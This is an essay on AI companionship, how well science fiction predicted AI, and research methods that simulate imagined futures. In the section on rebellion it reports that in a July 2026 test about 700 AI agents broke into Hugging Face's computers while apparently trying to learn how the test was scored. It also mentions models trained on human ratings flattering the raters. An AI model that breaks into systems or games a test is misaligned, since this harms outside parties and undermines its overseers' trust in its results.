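Estimates of how common AI companionship is depend on what researchers count. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed about a thousand teenagers for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, classified only 1.9% of messages as being about relationships or personal reflection. Both figures can be right, because the survey counted people, while the second study counted messages to ChatGPT, which is mainly a general assistant. ChatGPT has a billion users, so even a small share of its messages involves many people.

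The known harms include deaths. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October, and other families later sued too. These cases are reason enough for a company to change its product, but nobody can tell from lawsuits how often chatbots cause harm or comfort people who would otherwise have nobody to talk to.

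Statistics from the companies have a similar weakness. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have had such thoughts without a chatbot, and the figure does not measure whether talking to one helped or harmed them.

A four-week experiment with 981 people, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025), came closer to measuring an effect. The researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. Those who used the chatbot most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, and loneliness may have led some to use it more. Four weeks is also too short to show the effects of growing up with AI companions. Children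 who do so will be adults before anyone can compare their friendships with those of earlier generations, and much else will have changed by then.

Demand for companionship did not guarantee a successful business. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations in November 2025. According to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026), the company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer has bid just over $32 million for the platform, about 3% of its former valuation. It says the service will continue if a court approves the sale.

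Weizenbaum and Turkle worried about what people would feel for a machine, not who would own their conversations with it. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that the officials are trying to keep users' conversations out of the bankruptcy sale. The company says that adults' data will go to the buyer with the platform, but under-18s' accounts and data will not.

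## Fiction about AI compared with the AI that was built

A single film that resembles later technology is weak evidence that fiction can foresee what engineers miss, because people tend to forget the films that didn't. People often cite Spike Jonze's film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system, as proof of such foresight. It came out nine years before ChatGPT. In November 2026 the writer James Yu attempted a more systematic comparison of fiction with the AI that was built.

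In *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, Yu (2026) listed 15 features of how AI developed and scored well-known stories, novels and films from 0 to 5 on each. Five features concern how developers made AI, such as training data and human feedback, six concern what it could do, and four concern how people used it. The total scores of the five highest-scoring works are consistent with weights of about 40%, 35% and 25% for these groups. The last column of the table weights the groups equally.

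| Work | How AI was made (of 10) | What it could do (of 10) | How people used it (of 10) | Yu's total (of 100) | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) | 6.8 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 65 | 67 |
| Ken Liu, "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020) | 7.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 62 | 60 |
| Kim Stanley Robinson, *Aurora* (2015) | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 61 | 61 |
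| Robert Heinlein, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | 5.6 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 61 | 60 |
| William Hertling, *Avogadro Corp* (2011) | 6.8 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 60 | 63 |

Some fictional AIs closely resemble the ones that were built. Heinlein's nonfiction predictions did worst of the Big Three's, but in his fiction he invented a computer called Mike that stores more than 11,000 jokes and can't tell which are funny. Two people grade batches of jokes separately, and Mike works out the rule from their grades. When they disagree, Mike tends to side with the newer judge. Developers now train language models on human ratings in a similar way, and the models often flatter the people who rate them.

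Yu ranks *Her* and Liu's story "The Perfect Match" joint first for their depiction of a consumer assistant. But all five works in the table score 0 for AI that makes research discoveries, and none scores above 2 for scaling (the gains from more data and computing power). Yu found nothing from before 2017 that clearly describes the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

The order below first place means very little. Yu was the only judge, and under the weights above, one extra mark on one feature adds between 1.2 and 1.6 points, which is most of the gap between second place and fifth. With equal weights, Hertling would rise from fifth to second. Liu's story also had an unfair advantage because he published it in 2020, when language models could already write passable paragraphs.

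Yu also chose the works after seeing how AI turned out. If each story had a one in a thousand chance of matching the real history this well by luck, about five out of 5,000 stories about AI would match, enough to fill the table. A better test would fix the list beforehand, for example by taking every AI story shortlisted for a particular award before 2017, and would use several judges who could not see one another's scores.

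Another drawback of the rubric is that it gives little weight to social change, which is one of 15 features and accounts for about 6% of the total. Four of the top five works get 4 for it and Heinlein's gets 3, so it hardly affects the ranking.

### Three stories about people and machines

A total also hides the difference between an author's guesses about machines and observations about people. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", published in 1909, is very inaccurate about the machine. People live alone in identical underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food and music and lets them talk to one another at the press of a button. It is a single mechanical plant with tubes and a printed manual, and it cannot converse or write.

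Forster's characters are easier to recognise. Vashti, the main character, knows several thousand people but almost never meets one in person. She lectures on Australian music from her armchair and is annoyed when her son, whose face appears on a glowing plate in her hands, asks her to visit. A celebrated lecturer warns against first-hand ideas. When the music develops a fault, people complain and then get used to it. Each person understands only a small part of the Machine, so nobody can repair it when it fails.

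The Turkish students who practised mathematics with a chatbot and then did worse without it are a small real example of this dependence. But Forster also imagined that people would come to find touch disgusting and dread leaving their rooms, which has not happened. He later described the story as a reaction to one of H. G. Wells's early utopias, so he was arguing with the enthusiasts of his own day. The story has lasted because some people still share that enthusiasm.

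Chiang imagines a far better machine in his novella but is wrong about how people would make one. A company called Blue Gamma sells digients, artificial creatures that live in a virtual world, and two of its employees, Ana and Derek, spend years teaching them. One of the novella's main ideas is that experience can't be hurried, so a mind with twenty years of common sense takes twenty years to raise. Actual developers produced fluent language models in months by training them on enormous amounts of text.

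Chiang was much more accurate about what happens after the sale. Blue Gamma collapses, its virtual world goes out of date, and Ana and Derek have to look for money to move the digients to a new one. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many ChatGPT users were attached to, but soon restored it for paying customers because so many users protested. Character.AI's bankruptcy is even closer to the novella, although Chiang's characters worry about the digients' welfare, while the attorneys general in the real case worry about the users' privacy. Chiang had worked as a technical writer in the software industry, and he didn't need a correct theory of intelligence to see that an artificial companion would be a software product and that companies stop supporting old products.

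The film *Her* portrays well what an AI assistant does, but not why a company would sell it. Theodore, who is lonely and getting divorced, buys an operating system that calls itself Samantha, sorts his email and talks to him through an earpiece. Samantha has desires of her own, outgrows him and leaves. A company that depends on subscriptions has little reason to sell a companion that might leave its users. Awards Radar's *Illusions of Her* (2025) contrasts Samantha with Sol, a real chatbot instructed to be encouraging, positive and flirty, and argues that such a companion offers only a predictable loop of responses that keep the user's approval.

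The oddest mistake in the film *Her* concerns work. Theodore earns his living by writing other people's love letters, in a city where anyone can buy software that jokes, reads and composes music. Nobody in the film seems to wonder why Samantha, his own copy of that software, doesn't write the letters instead. Letters were among the first things people asked ChatGPT to write.

Jonze was right that lonely people would become attached to a machine that seemed to listen, but the idea was old. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman" (1816), a student falls in love with Olimpia, an automaton that does little more than sigh, and feels that nobody has ever understood him so well. Olimpia resembles Weizenbaum's ELIZA more than Samantha does, because all of her apparent understanding comes from the student. Some of the resemblance between *Her* and later products may also be imitation, since engineers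 can copy a film they have seen. PopMatters' *Her AI Woman* calls the film "far more influential than predictive".

### What the writers think they are doing

Two writers near the top of Yu's list deny that science fiction can predict the future. They follow Ursula Le Guin, who gave the best-known statement of this view in her introduction to *The Left Hand of Darkness*: "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive." She treats a story as a thought experiment, in which the writer supposes that something is so and sees what follows, in order to describe the present. The novel's characters, who have no fixed sex, were a comment on people as they already are.

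Le Guin also explains why so many imagined futures are grim. She compares extrapolation to feeding mice huge doses of a food additive to learn how small doses affect people. The mice get cancer, and a writer who exaggerates one trend while holding everything else constant nearly always concludes that liberty or life will end. If she is right, the number of AI disasters in fiction results from this method and doesn't indicate how dangerous AI is. Professional scenarios have the same limitation. In Mechanical Dolphin's *It's not about tomorrow, 1* (2021), a scenario planner who draws on Le Guin explains that planners choose futures for how usefully they challenge people's view of the present, not for how likely they are.

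Liu (2026), in *Why Science Fiction Can't Predict the Future*, argues that stories capture a society's anxieties but miss the solutions. In about 1900, he writes, 40% of American cars ran on steam, 38% on electricity and 22% on petrol. Steam was familiar and electricity was fashionable, while petrol cars were noisy and could injure the person cranking them. Historians have offered hundreds of explanations for why petrol won, including Texan oil and Henry Ford's persistence. Liu thinks a series of accidents decided the outcome and that the reasons look obvious only afterwards. This would explain why no novelist described the transformer, which was one of many designs researchers were trying.

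Liu is less convincing about a French picture from 1899 that shows a woman working the controls of a cleaning robot in the year 2000. He first calls it a miss, since robot vacuum cleaners run by themselves. Then he says that the artists "somehow nailed" the false promise of home robots, because he spends so much time freeing his own from thresholds and charging cables. The joke is good, but almost any failed prediction could be defended by reading it this way, and the picture can be an illuminating metaphor without the artists deserving credit for foresight.

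In Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future*, Robinson allows slightly more room for prediction. He argues that trend lines are unreliable because growth that looks steady is often the straight part of a curve that later flattens. Writers are left to study history, look hard at the present and guess. They can improve their guesses by looking for a force so large that it will shape everything else, as Asimov did with population in 1964 and Robinson does with climate change. They can also rule out futures that are impossible.

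Robinson's record of judging what can't happen is mixed. He has a strong case against travel to the stars, based on radiation and on how much human bodies depend on the Earth. But he also wrote that he rolled his eyes at warnings that computers would overtake people, and preferred to read them as a metaphor for a society that has lost control of its technology. AI systems have since proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the literal question deserved more attention than he gave it.

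According to a well-known remark, a good story should foresee traffic jams as well as the car, which is what many readers hope for from the genre. Goodreads' *Frederik Pohl Quotes* attributes the remark to the novelist and editor Frederik Pohl, but gives no source and labels its quotations as unverified. The idea was in print by 1953. *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution* (O'Toole, 2025) quotes an essay from that year in which Asimov says that predicting a car in 1880 would have been easy and predicting a traffic problem very hard. Heinlein wrote in 1966 that he knew of no author who had foreseen how cars would change courtship. In 1972 the editor Gardner Dozois added that some stories could predict the drive-in cinema, but hardly any could predict its effect on teenagers' sex lives.

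All of these earlier versions are complaints that writers usually miss social effects, whereas the line attributed to Pohl sets a standard for good stories. People who quote it as a description of what science fiction achieves are therefore saying the opposite of the original point.

In his 1970s lecture *The Ideas In Science Fiction*, Pohl put correct predictions down largely to luck, because writers had described tens of thousands of inventions and some were bound to appear. His example was *The Space Merchants*, which he wrote with Cyril Kornbluth around 1950. Its central warning was that advertising would come to control nearly everything people do, and he could not say that this had come any closer. Its background details had proved more accurate, including city dwellers who wear filters against polluted air. Pohl valued fiction as a catalogue of possible futures that includes their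 side effects. He said an analyst at the Sermon on the Mount might have foreseen St Peter's basilica, but only a science fiction writer would have foreseen church bingo.

### What stories keep getting wrong

If fiction describes the present, its errors about AI should reflect what people already hope and fear. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and identified four hopes, each paired with a corresponding fear.

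| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
| Machines that fulfil one's desires | People no longer needing one another |
| Power over others | Machines turning against their makers |

In each pair, the hope and the fear differ largely in who has control. This makes for good drama but leaves out much of what has happened so far. For example, there has been a recent shortfall in jobs for young workers in occupations exposed to AI, which is much narrower than the fear that humanity will become redundant.

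Control is also easier to dramatise when the machine has a body. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Prediction*, early writers were so taken with robots that they hardly noticed the computer until it was becoming commonplace. A human body also affects how the audience judges the machine. In *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, Dr. Pulaski doubts that the android Data is a person, and the script makes her look rude. ADH (2026), in *Justice for Dr. Pulaski*, recalls being indignant on Data's behalf and now thinks Pulaski had a point. Viewers were watching a likeable actor, so they already saw Data as a person before anyone argued about it.

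Stories also understate the size of the project. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, noticed this about space travel in *Science Fiction as Prediction* (1974). Judging by how few people built the moon rockets of 1930s fiction, he estimated that they would have cost between $50,000 and $500,000. The American space programme had spent about $50 billion by the first landing. He thought writers made such mistakes because they copied one another or because the plot required it. A handful of characters in a laboratory are easier to write about than an industry, which may be why even the best works on Yu's list do so badly on scaling.

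Rebellion is a harder case because something like it has occurred. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fiction usually has one machine with a grudge or a wish for freedom, but METR found that about 700 agents joined this attack and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. In Boyle (2026), *Get a reality check on 'Blade Runner' and other AI visions*, the linguist Emily Bender argues that describing such events as the work of rogue agents hides the companies responsible, and the law professor Ryan Calo calls OpenAI's conduct reckless. They are right that a rebellion plot distracts from the people who set up the test. But the agents' behaviour still matters, because a company can be reckless only if its systems might do something it did not intend.

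AI fiction also has a narrow group of authors and audiences. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the researcher Beth Singler complains that most AI stories are dystopias written by and for young white men. All five authors at the top of Yu's list are American. Cave and Dihal drew mainly on works familiar in the English-speaking world, so their four pairs may not apply elsewhere. In Japan, for example, the best-known robot of the 1950s was Astro Boy, a heroic child.

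The designer Chris Noessel has looked for stories about AI that film and television have not told. For the study he presents in *Untold AI video*, he collected public statements by groups that think about AI's future and compared their advice with the lessons of films and television programmes. *Untold AI* explains how he tagged each film or programme. *Demon Seed* implies that AI can be inherently evil, while an episode of *Rick and Morty*, in which a spaceship told to keep a girl safe starts attacking passers-by, implies that AI needs help to learn what is reasonable. Noessel calls the tagging more of a craft than a science, and like Yu he was the only judge. But he compared the results with concerns that other people had written down, so he could find what the stories left out as well as what they got right.

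According to SF Encyclopedia's entry, writers have generally had slightly more success predicting politics and society than technology. Arb found the reverse for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. Arb's figures cover only nonfiction by these three men, so the encyclopedia's claim could still be true of stories. But Arb's count is better evidence, because the encyclopedia gives only examples.

### Whether a story is evidence

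In a 2007 essay on "generalization from fictional evidence", Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, set out the main objection to using fiction. He complained that people who begin a discussion of AI with *The Terminator* treat the film's events as if they had happened, although its author chose every one. Once the film is in people's minds, it crowds out possibilities that nobody has filmed.

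Probability theory makes the objection precise. Evidence should change the odds of an event according to this rule:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the event will happen) / P(evidence if it will not)

Studios make films about robot uprisings because they sell tickets, and would make about as many whether or not real machines will ever rebel. Such a film should therefore barely change a viewer's estimate of the odds of an uprising. Fiction can be better evidence when the writer knows the subject. Nevil Shute, an aeronautical engineer, wrote a novel in 1948 about metal fatigue in aircraft, shortly before it caused several crashes. Because the novel was evidence only through his knowledge of aircraft, a reader who wanted to estimate the danger would have done better to ask him about metal fatigue directly.

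By the same rule, a story is no evidence against an idea. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, though his burned for days instead of exploding at once. President Roosevelt would have made a terrible mistake if he had dismissed Albert Einstein's 1939 letter about such bombs because he had come across the idea in Wells's novel. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people should usually ignore fiction and weigh the arguments directly.

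That advice works once someone has thought of the question. In 1964 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine far cleverer than any person would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Kaufman, 2026) quotes his next remark, that it was curious people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. Science fiction writers had raised the problem of control when few scientists were discussing it, though their stories had given Good no reason to think such a machine was likely.

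*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues more broadly that stories let people debate a fear, then dismiss it if it is unfounded or address it if it is not. This depends on readers being willing to debate. The novelist Charlie Jane Anders writes in *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype* (2026) that people keep asking how her invented machines are a commentary on ChatGPT, when they are not. Chiang told her that no author can guarantee that readers will interpret a story correctly, but that setting it in the distant future or an alternate past might help.

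A forecaster can avoid the problem by taking only the question from the story. Chiang's novella raises the question of what happens to artificial companions when their maker runs out of money. In 2022, a forecaster could have asked whether any company with a million users of its companion chatbots would declare bankruptcy by the end of 2026, and estimated the probability from the failure rate of technology start-ups.

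## Experiments and writing exercises that place people in an imagined future

A psychologist can build an imitation of a machine that does not exist yet and observe how real people react to it, whereas a novelist has to invent the reactions. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The science fiction science method*, name this approach after the genre and argue that behavioural scientists should use it far more often. They also repeat the remark about foreseeing the traffic jam, which they describe as Pohl's paraphrase of Asimov.

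The researchers start with a technology that does not exist yet but might soon. They simulate it, randomly assign people to different versions of the simulation, and record what people do as well as what they say. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups probably comes from the versions. For example, an experimenter studying AI in law could show two groups of clients the same contract, tell one group that a junior lawyer drafted it and the other that an unsupervised AI system did, and ask both groups what they would pay for it.

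### A car that must choose whom to kill

The best-known example is the three researchers' own 2016 paper, *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, in which they asked people to imagine a driverless car that must kill either its passenger or some pedestrians. In one study, 76% of participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But they did not want to own such a car. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 if the government did not regulate this choice and 21 if it required cars to minimise deaths. Such a requirement could therefore lead to more deaths if it kept people from switching to cars that crash less often.

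The researchers then put the dilemma online as a game called the Moral Machine, which collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world. The pictures varied in several features at once, such as the number and ages of the people in danger, so the researchers could estimate how much weight players gave to each feature. The answers differed between cultures. More recent studies have used virtual reality to put participants inside the car.

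Rahwan and colleagues credit this research with informing policy recommendations and later legislation. It is harder to say whether the research predicted behaviour, because nobody could yet buy a fully driverless car when they wrote, and the first ones to reach the public were taxis, whose passengers do not choose the car's ethics. In August 2023, about ten of these taxis stalled in San Francisco and caused a traffic jam, a problem the dilemma studies had not covered.

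Other experiments, from about a decade ago, are more relevant to generative AI. People played repeated games against software. Each player could gain by betraying the other, but both did better if they cooperated. People cooperated less with a machine that treated them fairly than with a human, because they considered it acceptable to exploit a machine. This finding matters in practice now that companies use AI agents to deal with customers. For example, a client might haggle more ruthlessly with a law firm's AI agent than with a junior lawyer.

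### Why most experimenters stay away

Scientists usually trust a laboratory result if it also holds outside the laboratory. Experiments set in an imagined future can't be checked this way, because that future doesn't exist and may never come. Rahwan and colleagues think this discourages researchers, and that the resulting lack of accepted methods discourages others.

They describe three ways a simulation can mislead. The participants may not behave like future users, since people are poor at predicting their own feelings even in familiar situations. The technology may turn out differently from the one simulated. About twenty years ago, surveys asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to enhance their minds, but it has not developed in that direction. Society may also change in the meantime, as when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept robots as carers.

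Written descriptions of a future are easy to produce, but participants fill in the missing details themselves, sometimes from science fiction they have seen. More realistic simulations can reduce this problem. An experimenter can build a mock app, for example, or have a hidden person operate a robot. In one experiment, participants took orders from a robot boss that blinked automatically while researchers watching on camera made its decisions. The most elaborate simulations house a whole crew in an imitation Mars base. However, elaborate staging may lead participants to act out the experimenters' idea of the future.

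Experiments that stage an imagined future cannot show what engineers will build or how society will change, so Rahwan and colleagues recommend choosing topics where these unknowns matter less. The technology should exist at least as a small prototype, and its effects should be moderate and appear quickly. An experiment can test which traits parents would select in an embryo, but not whether later generations would look down on people whose parents did not select any traits. For AI, they suggest narrow applications such as medical triage or lie detectors based on language models. Such lie detectors might make people more willing to accuse one another.

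This advice is sensible, but it excludes many of the effects that people most want to foresee. Experiments are much better for studying adoption and first reactions than slow social change. For example, an experiment can test whether clients accept a contract drafted by AI, but not what happens to a profession that stops training juniors for fifteen years.

What the method could have achieved in the past is also easy to overstate. Rahwan and colleagues ask readers to imagine that psychologists had simulated social media before it existed and noticed that users compared themselves unfavourably with others. But an experimenter in the 1990s would first have had to guess which features to simulate, and we know which ones mattered only because we have seen the result. A better argument for the method would compare old simulations with what people later did, much as Arb scored the novelists. The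 simulations would be hard to collect because they are scattered across many fields and have no common name to search for.

### Stories by people who would be affected

Researchers can also ask participants to imagine the future themselves. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, paid residents of European Union countries to write short stories about how generative AI could harm the news environment in five years' time. Each story had to have a setting, characters and a plot. The writers were news consumers, content creators (such as journalists and copywriters) and information technology workers, whom the researchers call technology developers.

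The researchers collected 156 stories in August and September 2023. They dropped 20 that were off topic and another 17 that showed at least two signs of being rushed or written by a chatbot, which left 119. They then sorted the harms in these stories into ten themes: well-being, labour, autonomy, legal rights, media quality, security, trustworthiness, politics, social cohesion and education. These themes covered 50 specific harms, such as addiction, clickbait and job loss.

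Afterwards, the writers said whether their story would change if the law required people to disclose their use of generative AI, as a draft of the EU's AI Act proposed. The last two columns of the table show the shares of writers who thought the rule would be highly effective or not effective at all.

| Group | Stories | What the group stressed more than others | Highly effective | Not effective |
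|---|---|---|---|---|
| News consumers | 35 | Mental harm; not knowing what to trust | 39% | 15% |
| Content creators | 41 | Declining quality of journalism; copyright | 34% | 29% |
| Technology developers | 43 | Security; technical remedies | 44% | 18% |

The differences mostly reflect the writers' own roles. Consumers imagined being harassed with fake pictures or getting hooked on an app. Creators described journalists deciding whether to use an unreliable tool because their competitors did. Developers proposed software patches and automatic fact-checkers, and they were the keenest on collaboration between technologists and journalists. Creators were the most doubtful about disclosure labels. Sceptics in all the groups thought readers would ignore the labels or malicious people would not add them, and some writers compared the labels with the warnings on cigarette packets.

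The evidence for some of these contrasts is weak. Kieslich and colleagues associate security with the developers, but few stories mentioned it, and a news consumer wrote the one they quote, about criminals hacking a radio station. They also do not report how many stories in each group mentioned each harm. All three groups wrote about job losses, fake news and polarisation, but newspapers were discussing these constantly in 2023, so the agreement may only mean that the groups had read the same news.

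None of the writers mentioned the environmental cost of generative AI, although experts had often raised it. They were asked to write about the news, so the omission may reflect the instructions more than the writers' own views. They were also asked only for harms, so the gloom of the stories is not evidence that they were pessimistic. The exercise is good at connecting a harm to a motive. An expert might list "inaccurate content", while in a story an editor publishes an unchecked article because a rival is about to publish first.

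### Stories by a language model

Paying people to write stories is slow, so Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, had GPT-4 write them. For each of the 50 harms, the model wrote three stories set in the United States in 2029. The researchers then gave the model the text of Article 50 of the AI Act, the final version of the disclosure rule, and had it rewrite each story as if the rule were law. Two of the researchers checked whether the stories depicted the intended harms, and kept 117 pairs of original and rewritten stories, covering 39 of the harms.

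They recruited 234 Americans, each of whom read three pairs, so six people rated every pair. The original stories had an average severity of 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, which fell by 0.38 when the rule applied. Ratings of how many people the harm would affect fell by 0.23 from 3.79. Severity fell most for copyright (by 0.89), loss of autonomy (0.72) and labour (0.63), while the changes for education, security and social cohesion were not statistically significant. For one harm, people growing tired of the news, the stories with the rule seemed slightly worse, perhaps because labels give readers one more thing to think about.

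These ratings are not evidence that the rule works. In one original story, an AI system invents a scandal and a candidate drops out of an election. In the rewritten version, the article carries an "AI-generated" tag and readers pay attention to the fact-checkers. A government would need to know whether readers do pay attention to such tags, and the sceptics in the earlier study thought they would not. GPT-4 assumed that they would, and the raters only judged the story that resulted. The raters also knew that the second story they read was a rewritten version of the first. A useful placebo would be to have a model rewrite the stories under an irrelevant law, such as one on fishing quotas. If severity also fell, some of the improvement would come from the model's habits.

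The model's stories also covered a narrower range of harms than the human writers' stories did. When the researchers asked simply for harms to well-being, nine stories in ten were about mental harm and none was about physical harm. The range widened only when they gave the model the list of harms that people had invented. Even then, it produced no usable stories about discrimination, possibly because OpenAI had trained it to avoid the subject.

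Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, extended the method to combinations of policies against political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested 31 measures against manipulation alone, which allows 2³¹, or about 2 billion, combinations. The researchers searched these with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates found so far. It looked for the highest value of

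*F* = α*M* − β*C* + γ*D*

where *M* is the fall in perceived harm after a model rewrites the stories, *C* is the cost, *D* is how much the public wants the measures, and the user chooses the weights α, β and γ. The researchers estimated the costs themselves.

Nobody could pay people to rate so many stories, so another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, stood in for them. On 18 test stories, its ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with average human ratings for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility. Yet individual raters in the 2024 study had hardly agreed with one another, with an average reliability of only 0.07. Both results are possible because averaging removes much of the individual variation. If 0.07 is the correlation between two people's ratings, the expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups of *k* people is

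0.07*k* / (1 + 0.07(*k* − 1))

which is 0.31 for groups of six and 0.73 for groups of 36, roughly the number who rated each test story. On severity, then, the model did about as well as a second panel of 36 people might have done, though 18 stories are too few to be sure. The formula is less kind to the 2024 study, since six people's average rating of a single story contains a lot of noise.

When the search considered only harm, it chose about 11 measures on average, and severity fell by 1.76 points. With equal weights, it usually chose just one, and severity still fell by 1.28 points. Perhaps one good measure accounts for most of the reduction, or the model may improve a story whenever the text says that somebody has acted. For political manipulation, the single measure was that technology companies should be transparent about how they collect and use data, which seems unlikely to stop a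 determined propagandist. The researchers say that the method captures perceived harm and should only be used to help policymakers decide what to study next.

Adding costs exposed some wishful thinking. The public wanted social media companies to label every AI-generated post, and the search tended to include such measures when cost had no weight. The researchers judged universal labeling unworkable because nobody can reliably identify all AI-generated posts.

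### Bad futures come more easily

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology. They interviewed half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after ChatGPT had become familiar. Whereas the stories about news had to be about harm, these students each imagined both a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely. They separately said what they expected to happen.

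When students described bad futures, they drew on familiar stories of robot uprisings and machine dictatorships, and about a third used a film as shorthand. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. Another student said *The Terminator* had influenced him even though he had never seen it.

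Students described good futures in much less detail than bad ones. They hoped for better healthcare or for robots that would wash the dishes, and mostly described a life like today's with fewer chores. Only a few mentioned a film, and one of the films was *Elysium*, in which the rich live comfortably on a space station above a ruined Earth. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "imagination gap".

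The gap is in what people can picture, not in what they expect. Most students thought the films exaggerated a real problem and that anything like their plots was 100 to 200 years away. They thought the modest good futures were more achievable. A few had become more hopeful about AI because the films seemed relentlessly negative. In the later interviews, students relied less on films and more on their own use of chatbots, and talked more about misinformation and jobs. They had largely stopped assuming that AI could not be creative.

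Vicsek and Pinter blame a shortage of positive stories. The interviews fit this explanation but cannot establish it, because there was no comparison group that had grown up without films like *The Terminator*. Disasters may also be easier to describe, since a war has events and victims, while a good future consists partly of things that do not happen. Asking the same students about a technology that few famous films depict, such as new building materials, would help to separate the two explanations. The sample was also small and young, though Vicsek and Pinter argue that Hungarian students know mostly the same Hollywood films as people elsewhere.

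Their proposed remedy is backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. This could improve a public debate in which people can say what to avoid but not what to aim for, though it would not provide an estimate of how likely the desired future is.

### Why a detailed story seems likely

Vivid stories also distort judgements of probability, even among professionals. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for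 the invasion and suspension together.

This is impossible if both figures are right. Every future that contains an invasion and a suspension also contains a suspension, so

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

for any two events. Tversky and Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Students made it too. They gave 2.2% to a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1% to a flood of that size caused by an earthquake in California.

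*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that the forecasters cannot have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", because each group saw only one version and had no reason to read it that way. Tversky and Kahneman think that a plausible cause makes people focus on how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that people then make too little allowance for the chance that the cause won't occur.

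But the experiment does not show which estimate was wrong. Forecasters who read only about a suspension may have given too low a figure because they did not think of Poland. In that case, the detailed version helped its readers by describing a route the others had missed. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. They also found that people make fewer conjunction errors when they think in frequencies, such as how many out of 100 people fit a description.

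The error grows with the length of the story. Suppose a scenario about the legal profession has ten steps, from a new drafting system to the closure of law schools, and each step has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each of them likely. The probability that all ten happen is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. The story is already less likely than not after four steps (41%). For all ten to have an even chance, each would need a probability of about 93%. Published scenarios such as *AI 2027* often have many more than ten steps, so a reader should expect some of them to fail even if the author has judged every one well.

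The 11% covers only one way the law schools could close. As with the fall in junior hiring, the same outcome could come about in other ways, and a forecaster has to add the probability of those to get the total chance of closure.

### Whether a film changes what people believe

If stories affect judgement, watching a film about AI might change what people think of the technology. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* reports a preliminary finding that people who had seen more robot films liked robots more. Surveys alone cannot show whether the films caused this, because people who like robots probably also choose to watch more films about them.

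Appel, Krause and colleagues avoided this problem in *Meaning Through Fiction* by choosing the film at random. They showed 29 students *Robot & Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends the robot that looks after him, and 27 students a comedy about time travel with no robots. The students answered questions about robots that care for the elderly, using five-point scales, after the film and again about two weeks later.

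| Measure | Difference straight after the film | Difference after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Having a clear idea of such robots | +1.00 | +0.97 |
| Willingness to use them | +0.16 (not significant) | +0.12 (not significant) |

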